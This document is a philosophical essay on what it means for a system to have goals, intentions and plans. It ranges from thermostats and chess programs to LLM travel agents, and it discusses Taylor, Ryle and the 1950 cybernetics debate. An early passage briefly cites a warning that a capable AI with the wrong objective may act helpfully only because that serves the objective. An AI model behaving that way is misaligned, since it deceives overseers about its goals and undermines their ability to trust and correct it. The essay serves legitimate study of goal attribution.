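# What it takes for a system to have goals, make plans and deliberate

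## Stating what is being attributed

A goal attribution is a statement that a behaviour, process or system has a certain goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives its form as "the goal of x is y", where y is an endpoint. People often make such statements about one another, and about dogs, companies, chess programs and the AI agents that book travel or write software. They also make related statements that a system intends something, has a plan or is weighing its options.

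Whether such a statement is true can matter a good deal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats identifying an artificial system's goals as basic to explaining, predicting and governing it. It also warns that a capable system with the wrong objective may still act helpfully because doing so serves that objective.

These words are used loosely, though. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that "agent" has no standard definition, and that researchers use it for a system that calls software tools, for one that pursues a multi-step objective independently and for one that adapts over time. "Goal" is ambiguous too. Two people can agree on every fact about a thermostat and still disagree about whether it has a goal, because one uses the word to mean that it keeps the room at a set temperature and the other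 to mean that it cares about the temperature.

### Function, goal, intention, plan, deliberation

The weakest claim is that a thing has a function, meaning that it is for something. A doorstop is for holding a door open, but if it is kicked away, nothing in it works to get the door held open again. Similarly, Okasha observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, since antlers are not an activity. Even when a creature's behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two can differ, so the benefit of the behaviour is not a reliable guide to its goal. Some freshwater plankton change their depth through the day in a way that keeps the light around them roughly constant, so constant light looks like the goal. But the benefit that explains why the behaviour evolved is probably something associated with light, such as escape from predators.

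A goal is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour is directed at bringing about or keeping. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) contrasts a river reaching the sea, which just happens, with a person going to the refrigerator to get food. If a chair is in the way, the person walks round it, and if the refrigerator is empty, the person tries the cupboard. This behaviour shows what philosophers call persistence (carrying on until the goal is reached) and plasticity (changing the means when circumstances change). A state is not a goal merely because the behaviour ends there. In *Tenth Lecture. Questions and Answers* (Kenny, Waddington and colleagues), the philosopher Anthony Kenny recalls Bertrand Russell's suggestion that the goal of a stretch of behaviour is whatever stage brings it to rest. Kenny objects that this would make getting into pyjamas the goal of all human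 activity.

A thermostat's behaviour is directed at a temperature that a person chose. A hungry dog nosing at a cupboard door is after food, and nobody set it that target. This is the usual contrast between having a goal and having a goal of one's own. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, describes it as a contrast between artefacts, which get their purpose from outside, and organisms, which seem to have theirs from within. Nahas argues that several twentieth-century disciplines worked with models that cast doubt on this contrast. The phrase "a goal of one's own" is also ambiguous, because an employee may take over her manager's sales target and pursue it as wholeheartedly as one she set herself. Anyone who says a system has "its own" goals should say whether they mean where the goal came from or what the system now does with it.

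Bacteria swim towards oxygen, a target nobody set them, but few people would say that they intend to reach it. An intention is a commitment to an action or outcome that guides and limits what the agent does next. It is more than a strong desire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains in its account of Michael Bratman's theory, someone may want above all to stay in bed and still intend to get up. The entry also describes a person who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which adopts Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention as "choice with commitment", lists what an intention does in the meantime. The reviewer fits this list well. She has to work out when to read the book, turns down work that would clash with the review, and checks her progress.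 She need not intend everything she expects to follow, such as the author's annoyance. Some people use the word more strictly. The biologist Conrad Waddington, in the discussion with Kenny and colleagues, took an intention to involve consciously formulating a wish, which the definition in terms of commitment leaves open.

An intention can exist without a plan. One of the Stanford entry's examples is intending to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation. A plan is an ordered set of steps adopted as means to a goal, such as buying flour and eggs now and turning on the oven next week. Plans are usually partial, and people fill them in as they go.

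Deliberation is considering alternative actions to decide which one to take, as a tenant does when comparing two flats before signing for one. Someone can have a plan without deliberating, like a cook who always follows the family recipe, or deliberate without having a plan, like a person hesitating between chocolate and toffee. Goals, plans and deliberation therefore do not form a hierarchy in which each level includes the ones below, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

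### A thermostat, a chess program and a travel agent

Three systems are useful test cases because they differ greatly in complexity. A thermostat compares a thermometer reading with a setting and switches the heating on or off according to the difference.

A traditional chess program generates the legal moves in a position, the replies to those moves, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions it reaches and plays the move that leads to the best score, assuming good play by the opponent. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) classes chess computers and smart route planners as "weak AI", meaning systems whose intelligence is narrower than a human's, for instance because they handle only a fixed task. Even here, it is not obvious what the goal is. It might be checkmate or a high score.

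The remaining system is an agent built on a large language model (LLM), which a user has asked to book a trip within a budget. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (2025) contains a typical request for a three-day trip from Missoula to Dallas in March 2022 for $1,900. The agent has to return two flights and a place to stay. A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time, and cannot look up a fare. Developers make it into an agent by running it in a loop with instructions, tools and some form of memory. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes most agents as little more than "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

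*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop of a software agent made by OpenAI, and an AI travel agent can run the same way. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a flight search for a certain city and date. The harness carries out the search, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer or act, and in Bolin's example this reasoning goes back into the prompt along with the tool results. When the text grows too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

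In *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), the planning agents have tools to search for flights, accommodation, restaurants and attractions, a tool to calculate costs, and a tool called "finish", which triggers a check that the plan is within budget. Conventional code outside the model therefore produces some of what looks like the agent's determination to stay within budget. Anthropic distinguishes agents, in which the model directs the process, from workflows, in which programmers set the path in advance, though both could book the same trip. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents with files that record their "beliefs, desires, plans, and observations" in plain language, and Bolin's software agent has a tool for updating its plan. Developers choose these labels, and it takes further argument to show that the contents of a file named "desires" function as desires.

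How often a system succeeds also settles little about whether it has goals, since people miss their goals too and a fixed script can hit a target every time. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes 120 travel tasks with nine tools, in which an important attraction might be closed on the chosen day or a flight might have few seats left. The best model tested, among those available in January 2026, produced a fully correct itinerary in 35.0% of cases, where a single slip such as going over budget made the whole plan count as incorrect.

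Someone who says "the agent has the goal of booking the trip for under $1,900" may mean only that this is what the agent is for, that it would search for another flight if the cheap one sold out, or that the goal has become the agent's own and is no longer just the user's. Saying that the agent "intends" to do something should mean more. For example, once it has settled on a Friday flight, it looks for hotels from Friday instead of starting over. For "it has a plan" to be true, the agent must have adopted steps that shape what it does, and for "it deliberated" to be true, comparing the options must have settled the choice. Establishing whether one of these claims is true does not settle the others.

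### What would make it true, and how anyone could tell

Even when people agree on what is being claimed, they differ over what would make it true. Their criteria fall into three broad kinds.

A behavioural criterion depends only on what a system does, or would do, in different circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example that to say Amelia is thirsty is to say that, other things being equal, she will drink if someone offers her water. The criterion has to include what she would do because she can be thirsty with no water in reach. On the same approach, a thermostat's goal would consist in facts such as that it would switch the heating on if someone opened a window in January. The entry also gives the standard objections that a good actor can produce all the behaviour of pain without being in pain, and that a man who believes it will rain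 may leave his umbrella at home because he likes getting wet.

The man without the umbrella is a reason to prefer a functional criterion, which classifies a state or activity by its role in linking inputs, other states and action, whatever it is made of. His belief about the rain would lead him to take an umbrella if he also wished to stay dry, but he has no such wish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) draws a comparison with mousetraps, since anything that traps or kills mice might be said to count as one. A functional criterion for wanting or intending demands much more than having a function, which even a doorstop has, because the state must interact with other states in the right way. In the chess program, such a state would combine with information about the opponent's replies to govern the choice of move.

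Under an inner-state criterion, the system must contain a particular kind of state; behaviour and general organisation are not enough. Some people who hold this view require a representation of the goal, while others require a conscious desire, which is a much stronger requirement. Okasha, who thinks representation is the most promising candidate, says it need not be conscious. He says one way a system can produce goal-directed behaviour is to represent the goal in an inner state, compare it with the actual state of affairs, and then change the latter. A thermostat fits this description rather well if its setting represents a temperature, which depends on what representation requires. The choice of criterion can change whether something counts as goal-directed. An insect that flies towards light counts in the debate among philosophers of biology that Okasha reviews, but not in the study of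 animal cognition, where researchers reserve the term for behaviour that stems from something like beliefs and desires.

Writers often confuse what makes an attribution true with how anyone could find out whether it is true. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when an inner program guides it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that nobody can observe the program, so people must be judging by something else. As Okasha replies, this objection concerns how people tell that a process is goal-directed, and the program could still be what makes their judgement correct.

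The *Portia* spider takes long detours to reach its prey, losing sight of it on the way, and seems to scan the terrain beforehand as if choosing a route. Experiments indicate that it follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view. Whether this counts as planning depends on what the word means. If planning requires working out steps in advance, the detours were misleading evidence of it. If taking such detours were enough, the spider would be a planner with a surprisingly simple mechanism.

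Some philosophers deliberately connect the two questions. Richard Taylor claims that pursuing goals is what having a mind consists in, not evidence of a mind behind the pursuit. His claim is about what makes an attribution true, but it also affects what observers need to look for. Daniel Dennett goes further and counts a system as having beliefs and desires if treating it that way lets observers predict it usefully and extensively. List notes that this makes agency seem to depend largely on the observer, which many people will find hard to accept. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also points out that, in practice, several different sets of beliefs and goals may yield the same predictions, with perhaps no fact about which set a system really has. Hunger, fear and mating are at least sensible guesses about an animal's drives, but researchers are unsure which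 drives, if any, language models have.

### The decisions in order

Someone who begins with a test will tend to let the test decide what the word means. It is safer to settle the meaning first:

1. Which system is the claim about? The language model alone, the model with its instructions and tools, and the company's whole product are different candidates. The model that books the trip can teach algebra under another prompt.
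2. What exactly does the claim attribute: a function, a goal, a goal of the system's own, an intention, a plan or deliberation? And with what content? "A trip under $1,900" and "an itinerary that passes the budget check" are different goals.
3. Is the activity itself what the claim amounts to, or is it a sign of something else?
4. Which observations of behaviour would count for the claim, and would a simpler explanation predict the same ones?
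5. Does it matter how the system produces the behaviour? If so, is the right organisation or a representation enough, or must there be understanding or consciousness?
6. If the claim is about an intention, a plan or deliberation, what evidence is there for that in particular, beyond the evidence for a goal?
7. Where someone can examine the system's workings, does what they find there agree with what the behaviour suggested?

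## Deciding whether goal pursuit is evidence of a mind or what a mind is

Goal pursuit could be evidence of a mind, or it could be part of what having a mind is. Fever illustrates the difference. Shivering is only a sign of fever, so a doctor who sees a patient shivering can still ask whether the patient has one. A reading of 40°C settles the question, because a raised body temperature is what a fever is. Suppose a tenant compares two flats and takes the cheaper one. On an evidential claim, her conduct is a sign of a mind, which does the comparing out of sight. On a constitutive claim, comparing and choosing are part of what having a mind is, and her conduct does not point to anything further.

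Evidence that a system has a mind is easily confused with what a mind is. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* opens with a passage in which the psychologist William James calls the pursuit of ends and the choice of means "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality". James says that nobody credits sticks and stones with a mind, because they move only when something pushes them. His claim reads most naturally as one about evidence, since a mark of something's presence is usually distinct from the thing itself. Even a perfectly reliable mark would only indicate the thing, as thunder indicates lightning.

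### Taylor's argument

The constitutive claim is part of Richard Taylor's attack on dualism, the view that a person is a body joined to a nonphysical mind or soul. Taylor's *Metaphysics* (1963) has a chapter titled "The mind as a function of the body", and in 1969 he published an article called "How to Bury the Mind-Body Problem". According to Novy's (2010) lecture outline, *The Mind as a Function of the Body*, the chapter's basic claim is that persons are physical objects, and that they differ from "mere" physical objects in having psychological attributes, which Taylor explains through certain bodily functions or identifies with them.

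He does not quite claim in any of the following passages that having a mind consists in deliberating, choosing means to ends and pursuing goals, so this thesis is best treated as a reconstruction of his view.

Critics of Taylor's *Metaphysics* quote two of his replies to dualism. Groothuis's *Minds, Bodies, and Persons* defends dualism against the 1983 edition, where Taylor observes that dualists start from the apparent gulf between persons and physical objects: a person can think about a rock, but a rock cannot think about a person. Taylor replies that the real difficulty is to see "how anything at all can deliberate, choose, repent, think, be virtuous or wicked", and a soul does not remove that difficulty. Ahmad's *The Nature of Mind*, which also sides with Descartes, quotes a blunter version. If a soul can think, Taylor says, we can equally well say that a body can, "in precisely the same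 manner" as the dualist supposes a soul does.

In the third passage, his abstract of "Thought and Purpose" in *Abstracts from Inquiry* (1969), Taylor concludes that the concepts of agency and purpose seem necessary for understanding thought. This is weaker than the constitutive claim. Understanding what a traffic jam is requires the concept of a road, but a traffic jam does not consist in a road.

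Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. People deliberate, choose means to ends and pursue goals, and rocks do not.
2. Dualists explain the difference by saying that a person has a soul or mind, a nonphysical thing that does the deliberating.
3. Whatever is puzzling about a body's deliberating is just as puzzling about a soul's.
4. So a soul does not help to explain how people deliberate, and it brings the extra problem of how souls and bodies are connected.
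5. Apart from a soul, there is nothing that having a mind could be over and above deliberating, choosing and pursuing goals.
6. So having a mind consists in doing these things.

Steps 1 to 4 are in the passages that Groothuis and Ahmad quote. Step 5 is an addition, and without it the argument shows only that a body might be the thing that thinks. It is also the easiest step to doubt, because someone can deny that souls exist and still hold that a mind requires conscious experience, or a brain in a certain condition, as well as the activities on the list.

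Taylor himself seems to take a similar view of particular mental states. Groothuis reports his discussion of experiments that artificially produce the bodily changes that go with fear. The subjects describe a state vaguely like fear but are not afraid of anything. Taylor answers that psychological states are identical with "unfamiliar states of matter", which the ordinary methods of biology, chemistry and physics may miss. But if fear is an unusual state of the body, running away is a sign of fear, not what fear consists in.

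The two positions can be reconciled if one is about having a mind at all and the other is about being in a particular mental state. Similarly, knowing a language consists in being able to talk and understand, even though each spoken word is a particular disturbance of the air. Still, anyone who cites Taylor for the view that inner states do not matter leaves out a major part of what he wrote.

### The hidden thinker

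Novy's outline also sets out the inference that Taylor rejects. People think and believe things and bodies do not, so people are not bodies. The argument adds that people have bodies, and concludes that a person must be a nonphysical thing somehow attached to a body. Taylor thinks the mistake is the premise that bodies do not think. If people are physical objects of a special sort, some bodies do think. Novy's notes on the soul include the joke "My soul is a nonphysical marble!" The point is presumably that being nonphysical does not make a thing able to think, since a marble without weight or colour still could not deliberate.

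The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, whose work Groothuis describes, also drew this inference. He stimulated the brains of conscious patients with epilepsy. One patient, on an operating table in Montreal, vividly remembered laughing with cousins on a farm in South Africa while remaining aware of the operating room. Penfield concluded that the brain has "a switchboard operator as well as a switchboard". Taylor's question applies to the operator too. How does it tell the farm from the operating room? If it can do this without further explanation, perhaps a brain can too. Penfield's observations fit the idea that one part of the brain kept track of the room while another produced the memory, and they give no reason to prefer an operator outside the brain.

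Groothuis has two serious replies. One, which he borrows from the philosopher William Hasker, is that materialists gain no simplicity by dropping the soul if they must then credit matter with properties unlike any it has elsewhere. This seems right as far as it goes, and it leaves the two views equally strange. That is enough for Taylor, because the dualist must still account for the soul and its connection to the body. But it doesn't establish what having a mind consists in. Ahmad's irritation is partly justified, since "in the same manner as a soul" doesn't explain how a body thinks.

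The other reply concerns explanation. We can say which part of a car holds the petrol (the tank) and which part turns it (the front wheels). Groothuis says it is therefore natural to ask what enables a professor to think when his chair cannot, and that "people think and chairs don't" only repeats the difference. He directs this at philosophers who treat "person" as a basic notion, but the argument applies equally to anyone who answers "having a mind just is thinking and choosing".

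However, the car example can also be used to argue the other way. The front wheels make the car turn, but its turning is its change of direction, which anyone on the pavement can see. The constitutive claim is only about what an activity is. What makes the activity possible is a separate question, which remains open for both brains and machines.

### Ryle and the problem of other minds

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, had already attacked the same picture under the name "the ghost in the machine". The first chapter, *Descartes' Myth*, presents it as the doctrine that physical things exist in space and time, while mental things exist only in time. On this view, bodies share a space in which events in one are mechanically connected with events in others, but mental events take place in "insulated fields", one for each person.

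Ryle thought this doctrine rests on a mistake about what kind of word "mind" is. He compared it to the mistake of a visitor who sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields of Oxford and then asks where the university is. The visitor takes the university for another building, when it is the way the buildings he has seen are organised. According to Ryle, someone who has watched a person argue, joke and play chess well, and then asks about the mind behind it all, is likewise looking for one more item. He held that intelligent performances are the workings of a mind, not clues to them.

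That is a clearer constitutive claim than any in Taylor's passages. Ryle and Taylor reach it differently. Ryle argues from how mental words function, and he thinks the question whether a person is really mind or really matter is badly formed. Taylor answers that a person is matter. Ryle would have rejected an appeal to unfamiliar states of matter because they are still hidden occurrences, located in the body instead of the mind.

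The phrase "having a mind" encourages the mistake of treating a mind as an object that someone owns. In the dialogue *On the Nature of the Mind* (2014), a character called Richard is puzzled that we speak of having both a mind and a body, and asks who or what has them. On a constitutive view, the puzzle comes from taking "have" too literally. Saying that a man has a limp means that he walks unevenly, not that he owns an object called a limp.

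This matters a great deal for the problem of other minds, which is the problem of how anyone can know that other people have minds. If minds are insulated fields, each person has observed only their own and must infer all the others from behaviour. That inference is very weak, like concluding that every house on a street has a piano because one's own does. On the constitutive claim, no such inference is needed. Someone who watches the tenant check the rents, go back to measure the second bedroom and sign for the cheaper flat has watched some of her mind at work.

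An observer can still be wrong, since she may have signed the lease the day before and only been passing the time. It is the same kind of mistake as thinking a man on a riverbank is fishing when he is holding the rod for a friend. More watching, or a question, will normally correct it. The doubt is now about whether she was comparing the flats, not whether something exists behind the comparing.

Not everything has to be observable, either. The tenant might have done the whole comparison silently on the bus. Dualists often point out that a person's thoughts are private. Taylor replies, in Novy's outline, that this shows only that other people can observe some of a person's states and not others. Ahmad gives the example of a novelist who imagines a wealth of images while her outward behaviour is mostly small movements of the hand and fingers. He concludes that behaviour at best lets us infer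 the mental state that produces it.

Ahmad is right about how an outsider would find out what the novelist is thinking, but the conclusion about what her thinking is does not follow. Trying out an ending and rejecting it is something she does whether or not her hand moves, so a constitutive claim about deliberating can include it, though a claim about visible behaviour could not. But observers must often infer this activity, so the constitutive claim helps less with the problem of other minds than it first seemed to.

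### Whether Taylor was a functionalist

Ahmad groups Taylor with Ryle, David Armstrong and Kathleen Wilkes, who explicitly defends a form of functionalism. Ahmad dislikes their shared habit of making the mind-body problem disappear instead of solving it, but the four don't share a theory. Functionalists today apply the functional criterion to mental states and take the role in question to be a causal one. Taylor disagrees with them on three points, although the title "The mind as a function of the body" makes him sound like a functionalist.

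One possibility is that psychological states are identical to states of matter. If a desire is some unfamiliar state of a living body, a machine could have all the organisation a functionalist requires and still lack the desire.

Another is his theory of action, set out in *Action and purpose* (Taylor, 1966). As *Taylor's Agency Theory* (Lee, 1999) summarises it, the agent causes a free action and earlier events do not causally determine it, so a chain of causes can begin with a person. The theory also holds that when someone acts for a reason, the reason does not cause the action. If a woman goes to the kitchen because she is thirsty, a functionalist says that her thirst was among the causes of her going. Taylor says that she was the cause, and that her thirst explains what she was doing without causing it.

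This is hard to reconcile with the chapter on the mind. In Novy's outline, the case against epiphenomenalism (the view that mental states are by-products of the body with no effects of their own) depends on the premise that ideas, feelings and desires influence what people do. A functionalist would accept this premise. Taylor has to say that desires can influence free action without causing it, and it is unclear what that influence would be.

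The remaining disagreement concerns purpose. In the abstract of "Thought and Purpose", Taylor orders five concepts: being, change, causation, action and purpose. Being applies to everything, and each later concept applies to fewer things. Each also makes sense only in terms of the ones before it, so nothing could have a purpose in a world without action. But he says that attempts to reduce action to causation seem clearly to have failed, and that attempts to reduce purpose to action are unpromising. He had already opposed a definition of purpose for machines in an exchange with Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener in 1950. A functionalist account of wanting or intending tries to build purpose out of states and their causes, which is the sort of reduction he did not expect to succeed.

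Taylor claimed that a mind consists in certain activities, but in his theory of action he held that no description in terms of causes and effects captures what those activities are. He was therefore not a functionalist in today's sense.

### Taking the claim and leaving the rest

A person can accept the constitutive claim without accepting agent causation. Two people may agree that a marriage consists in a valid exchange of vows but disagree about what makes a vow valid. Similarly, they may agree that having a mind consists in deliberating, choosing and pursuing goals, while one thinks that choosing requires an agent who starts a new chain of causes and the other thinks it is an ordinary causal process in which wants and beliefs lead to action. Free will does not appear in steps 1 to 6, and the parity argument about souls works equally well on either account of choice.

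But anyone who rejects Taylor's theory of action should also stop citing him on machines. Each search made by the travel agent built on a language model follows from the prompt, the model's computations and perhaps some random numbers, all of which are events. On Taylor's theory, the system performs no free actions, because no agent starts anything. Random numbers do not change this, since no agent causes them either. If deliberating and choosing are free actions, the travel agent does neither. A defender of machine minds has to reject this part of Taylor's theory and argue independently for a causal account of choice.

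Taylor's response to the dualist still answers the objection that a computer cannot think because it is only matter, or only circuits, since it is no clearer how brain tissue thinks. This removes one reason to deny that computers think but gives no reason to believe that they do, because his argument never shows that any particular body other than a person's deliberates.

The philosopher Keith Gunderson made a similar distinction in the same volume of the journal that published "Thought and Purpose". In his own summary, also in *Abstracts from Inquiry*, he rejects three quick ways of settling whether machines can think. One is that machines obviously cannot think because they do only what people program them to do. Another is that the meanings of "machine" and "think" rule it out. The third is that machines obviously can think because they do things that would require thought if we did them.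 Gunderson says he is claiming this more than arguing for it, and recommends examining case by case what machines actually do.

A constitutive claim does not license the last of those shortcuts, because it applies to software only if the software carries out the same activity as a person. Finding two flights and a hotel for under $1,900 takes a person some thought. Software that finds them has not necessarily done the same thing, since a table of ready-made itineraries could produce the same result.

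It is also unclear which activities are enough for having a mind. Taylor's list in *Metaphysics* includes deliberating, choosing, repenting, and being virtuous or wicked. A thermostat pursues a goal in a modest sense, but it does not repent. Someone who argues that a system has a mind because it pursues goals is using a much shorter list than Taylor's, and needs a separate argument that the shorter list is sufficient.

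### Paralysis, acting and circularity

A paralysed woman who wants a drink of water does nothing to get one. If having a mind, or even a goal, were just a matter of behaving in certain ways, she would have neither. Defenders of that view usually reply that she would reach for the glass if she could move. This is true, but only because of the condition she is in now. Two patients might lie equally still, with only one of them wanting water, and the difference in what they would do if they could move must come from a difference in their present condition. So the reply suggests that having a mind or a goal depends on inner organisation rather than behaviour.

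A better reply in defense of the constitutive claim is that the woman is doing a good deal. She may be wondering whether the nurse will come before noon, or deciding to ask for water before asking for the window to be opened. Deliberating does not require working limbs. But she cannot show that she is deliberating, so a doctor who wants to know whether she is thinking must rely on indirect signs, just as a dualist would.

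Dreamless sleep is a harder case for the claim than paralysis, because a sleeper may be neither deliberating nor pursuing anything, yet still has a mind. The claim therefore has to be about what someone is able to do, just as a French speaker keeps the ability to speak French while asleep. This change causes no problem for people, but it makes the claim harder to apply to anything else, because one successful performance does not establish an ability.

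Ahmad offers the reverse case, behaviour without a mental state. A patient unconscious after a stroke may still move, both by reflex and spontaneously. He uses the example against Armstrong, who defined a mental state as a state of the person apt for producing certain behaviour. The damaged condition of the patient's brain would seem to meet that definition. The example is weaker against a claim about goal pursuit, because a jerking leg does not adjust its movement to get around an obstacle.

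The perfect actor raises a different difficulty. On stage, he can search frantically for his keys exactly as someone who had lost them would, without wanting to find them. Watching him in a wider range of circumstances would usually reveal the difference. If the keys turned up in the first minute, he would overlook them, because the script has him searching until the end of the scene, and after the show he would go home without them. His goal throughout is to give a good performance. An audience that thought he was really looking for his keys would be wrong about his goal but right that he had a mind.

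If the actor never gave himself away, he would search every room, take the keys when he found them and unlock the door with them, wherever anyone had hidden them. It would then mean little to say that he doesn't really have the goal of finding his keys, even if he wants them only for the performance. Similarly, an actor who plays a bookkeeper and correctly does a firm's accounts for a year has done the accounts. But a year of convincing groans would not put him in pain. The actor is therefore a serious objection to constitutive claims about feelings and a much weaker one to constitutive claims about goals. The travel agent's messages may sound eager only as an act, but its search for a cheaper flight is not an act in the same sense.

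The charge of circularity is more serious. "Deliberating" and "choosing" are already mental words, so saying that having a mind consists in deliberating and choosing seems to mean only that it consists in doing what minds do. The charge is unfair as a complaint about the dispute with dualists. "A trial consists in hearing evidence and reaching a verdict" uses legal words throughout, but it would still correct someone who thought the trial was a further event, separate from the hearing and the verdict. Taylor can also reply that he never promised a definition in non-mental terms, and that there isn't one if purpose is irreducible.

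For someone assessing a machine, though, circularity is an obstacle. On the constitutive claim, the travel agent has at least part of a mind if it deliberates about flights. But the dispute was over whether generating and comparing fares counts as deliberating, and the claim doesn't settle that. One way out is to define the activities without mental words, so that an observer can check for them. Those definitions then need defending, because they may be too broad. If pursuing a goal is keeping some state of affairs steady, and pursuing a goal is enough for a mind, then thermostats have minds. The alternative is to leave "deliberating" with its ordinary meaning, which excludes thermostats but gives no way to tell whether the travel agent qualifies. Goal pursuit looks like the easiest item on Taylor's list to define without mental words, because an observer can test for persistence and plasticity.

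## Testing for a goal by watching behaviour

Persistence and plasticity are easiest to see when something is in the way. William James illustrated this with iron filings and Romeo, in a passage that *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* quotes. Filings move straight to a magnet, and Romeo walks straight to Juliet, when nothing is in between. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stick to the card, but if a wall blocks Romeo, he climbs it or finds a way round. James also compared a stream of air bubbles with a frog, each rising under an upturned jar full of water. The bubbles collect at the top of the jar, while the frog explores, swims back down and gets out under the rim.

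A judge can therefore begin by blocking the usual route. The frog is a better example than the wall because it must first move away from the surface to reach it. An object that a force merely pulls upwards will not do that.

The judge can also take away the usual means. D. A. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman, taught rats to swim through a maze to a box of food, then put in a raised floor so that they had to wade. Wading takes different movements and feels different, so rats that had learned only a series of strokes would have had to learn the maze again. After a single run, the rats did as well wading as they had swimming. This is good evidence that they had not learned a fixed set of movements, but weaker evidence that they were after the food, because a rat that wanted to get out of the water would have headed for the same box.

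### A classification for animals and machines

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to describe goal-seeking in terms that would fit machines as well as animals. They treat the object as a closed box. The observer records its inputs (outside events that change it) and its outputs (changes it produces in its surroundings) and ignores what is inside. Behaviour is any change in the object in relation to its surroundings. The authors then sort behaviour in four steps:

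1. Is it active or passive? Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone is passive, and so, more surprisingly, is a soaring bird, because the energy that carries it stays in the air around it.
2. Is it purposeful or random? Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.
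3. Does it use feedback? Some purposeful behaviour corrects itself on the way, using signals from the goal. A frog's strike at a fly does not, since it is probably over before any news from the eye could reach the muscles.
4. Is it predictive? An amoeba just follows whatever it is reacting to. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to foresee two paths.

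The second step causes most of the trouble. It is meant to show that not all machines have purposes. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands don't move toward any final position. A gun can hit a target, but it can also fire at random. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose, because reaching the target is part of how it works.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, but argues that purpose in voluntary action is a physiological fact. Someone who decides to drink selects the result, the glass at her lips, without having to choose each muscle movement. That may be true, but it doesn't help with a torpedo, because the observer can't ask it what it selected and the method rules out looking inside.

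The third step is the paper's lasting contribution. In negative feedback, the gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next, and the correction opposes the gap. If a machine measures its error *e* and corrects by *k* times that amount, its next error is (1 − *k*)*e*. When *k* is 0.5, an error of 10 shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. When *k* is 2.5, an error of 10 becomes −15 and then 22.5, so the machine overshoots further each time and never reaches the goal.

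Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback. An observer who counted only successes would overlook that the patient is plainly trying to drink, even though the way he misses is better evidence of that goal than a lucky success would be.

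"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological", which traditionally means "directed to an end", for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. It suggests that people had distrusted the word because it seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect. In feedback, the cause comes first. A target-seeking torpedo turns because of the current angle between its course and the ship, not because of the later explosion.

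The authors say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they then describe purposeful behaviour without it. Nahas suggests that they use "feedback" in two senses. A signal from the goal has to start any purposeful behaviour, as the sight of the fly starts the frog's strike, but only teleological behaviour needs correction throughout.

### The exchange of 1950

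Seven years later, Richard Taylor attacked nearly every part of this. *Philosophy of Science* printed his paper, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and his rejoinder in its October 1950 issue.

Some critics object that the definitions admit too much. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, points out that a static object exhibits "behaviour" under the definition if the things around it move, so a lamp-post exhibits behaviour whenever a car passes. He also notes that the definitions leave "correlation" undefined. If it has its ordinary meaning of some mutual relationship between two things, almost any final state qualifies, including that of a run-down clock, which stops at a definite time with its hands in a definite position relative to the door.

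Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, reports another example, a torpedo that a ship pulls along by a rope tied to its nose. The rope corrects the torpedo's course if it drifts, and the torpedo will eventually hit the ship. The 1943 scheme can exclude this case because the ship supplies the energy, which makes the torpedo passive. But one could easily add a motor and leave the steering to the rope, and the torpedo would then no longer be passive.

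Taylor's other main objection is that behaviour can be directed at a goal that does not exist. The definition requires another object or event for the behaving object to reach. An alchemist who spends his life looking for the philosopher's stone has no such object to stand in any relation to, in time or in space, but his search is as purposeful as a search for something that exists.

Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. According to Malapi-Nelson, they replied that he was still thinking in terms of Newtonian physics, whereas causes in complex systems do not work in a straight line. They called some of his points merely verbal and declined to discuss others. The reply about Newtonian physics has some force against anyone who thinks a machine can only respond to pushes, but it does not answer the example of the alchemist.

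Nahas notes that they also extended their scheme to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. This seems to have been a mistake, because requiring the object to supply its own energy had excluded many things that merely settle somewhere, including the towed torpedo.

Their one fair complaint was that Taylor had not said what he thought purpose was. He did so in his rejoinder, where he proposed that behaviour is purposeful when the agent desires some future thing, believes that behaving in a certain way will bring it about, and behaves accordingly. Neither the desire nor the belief has to be conscious. In Taylor's broad sense of belief, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it.

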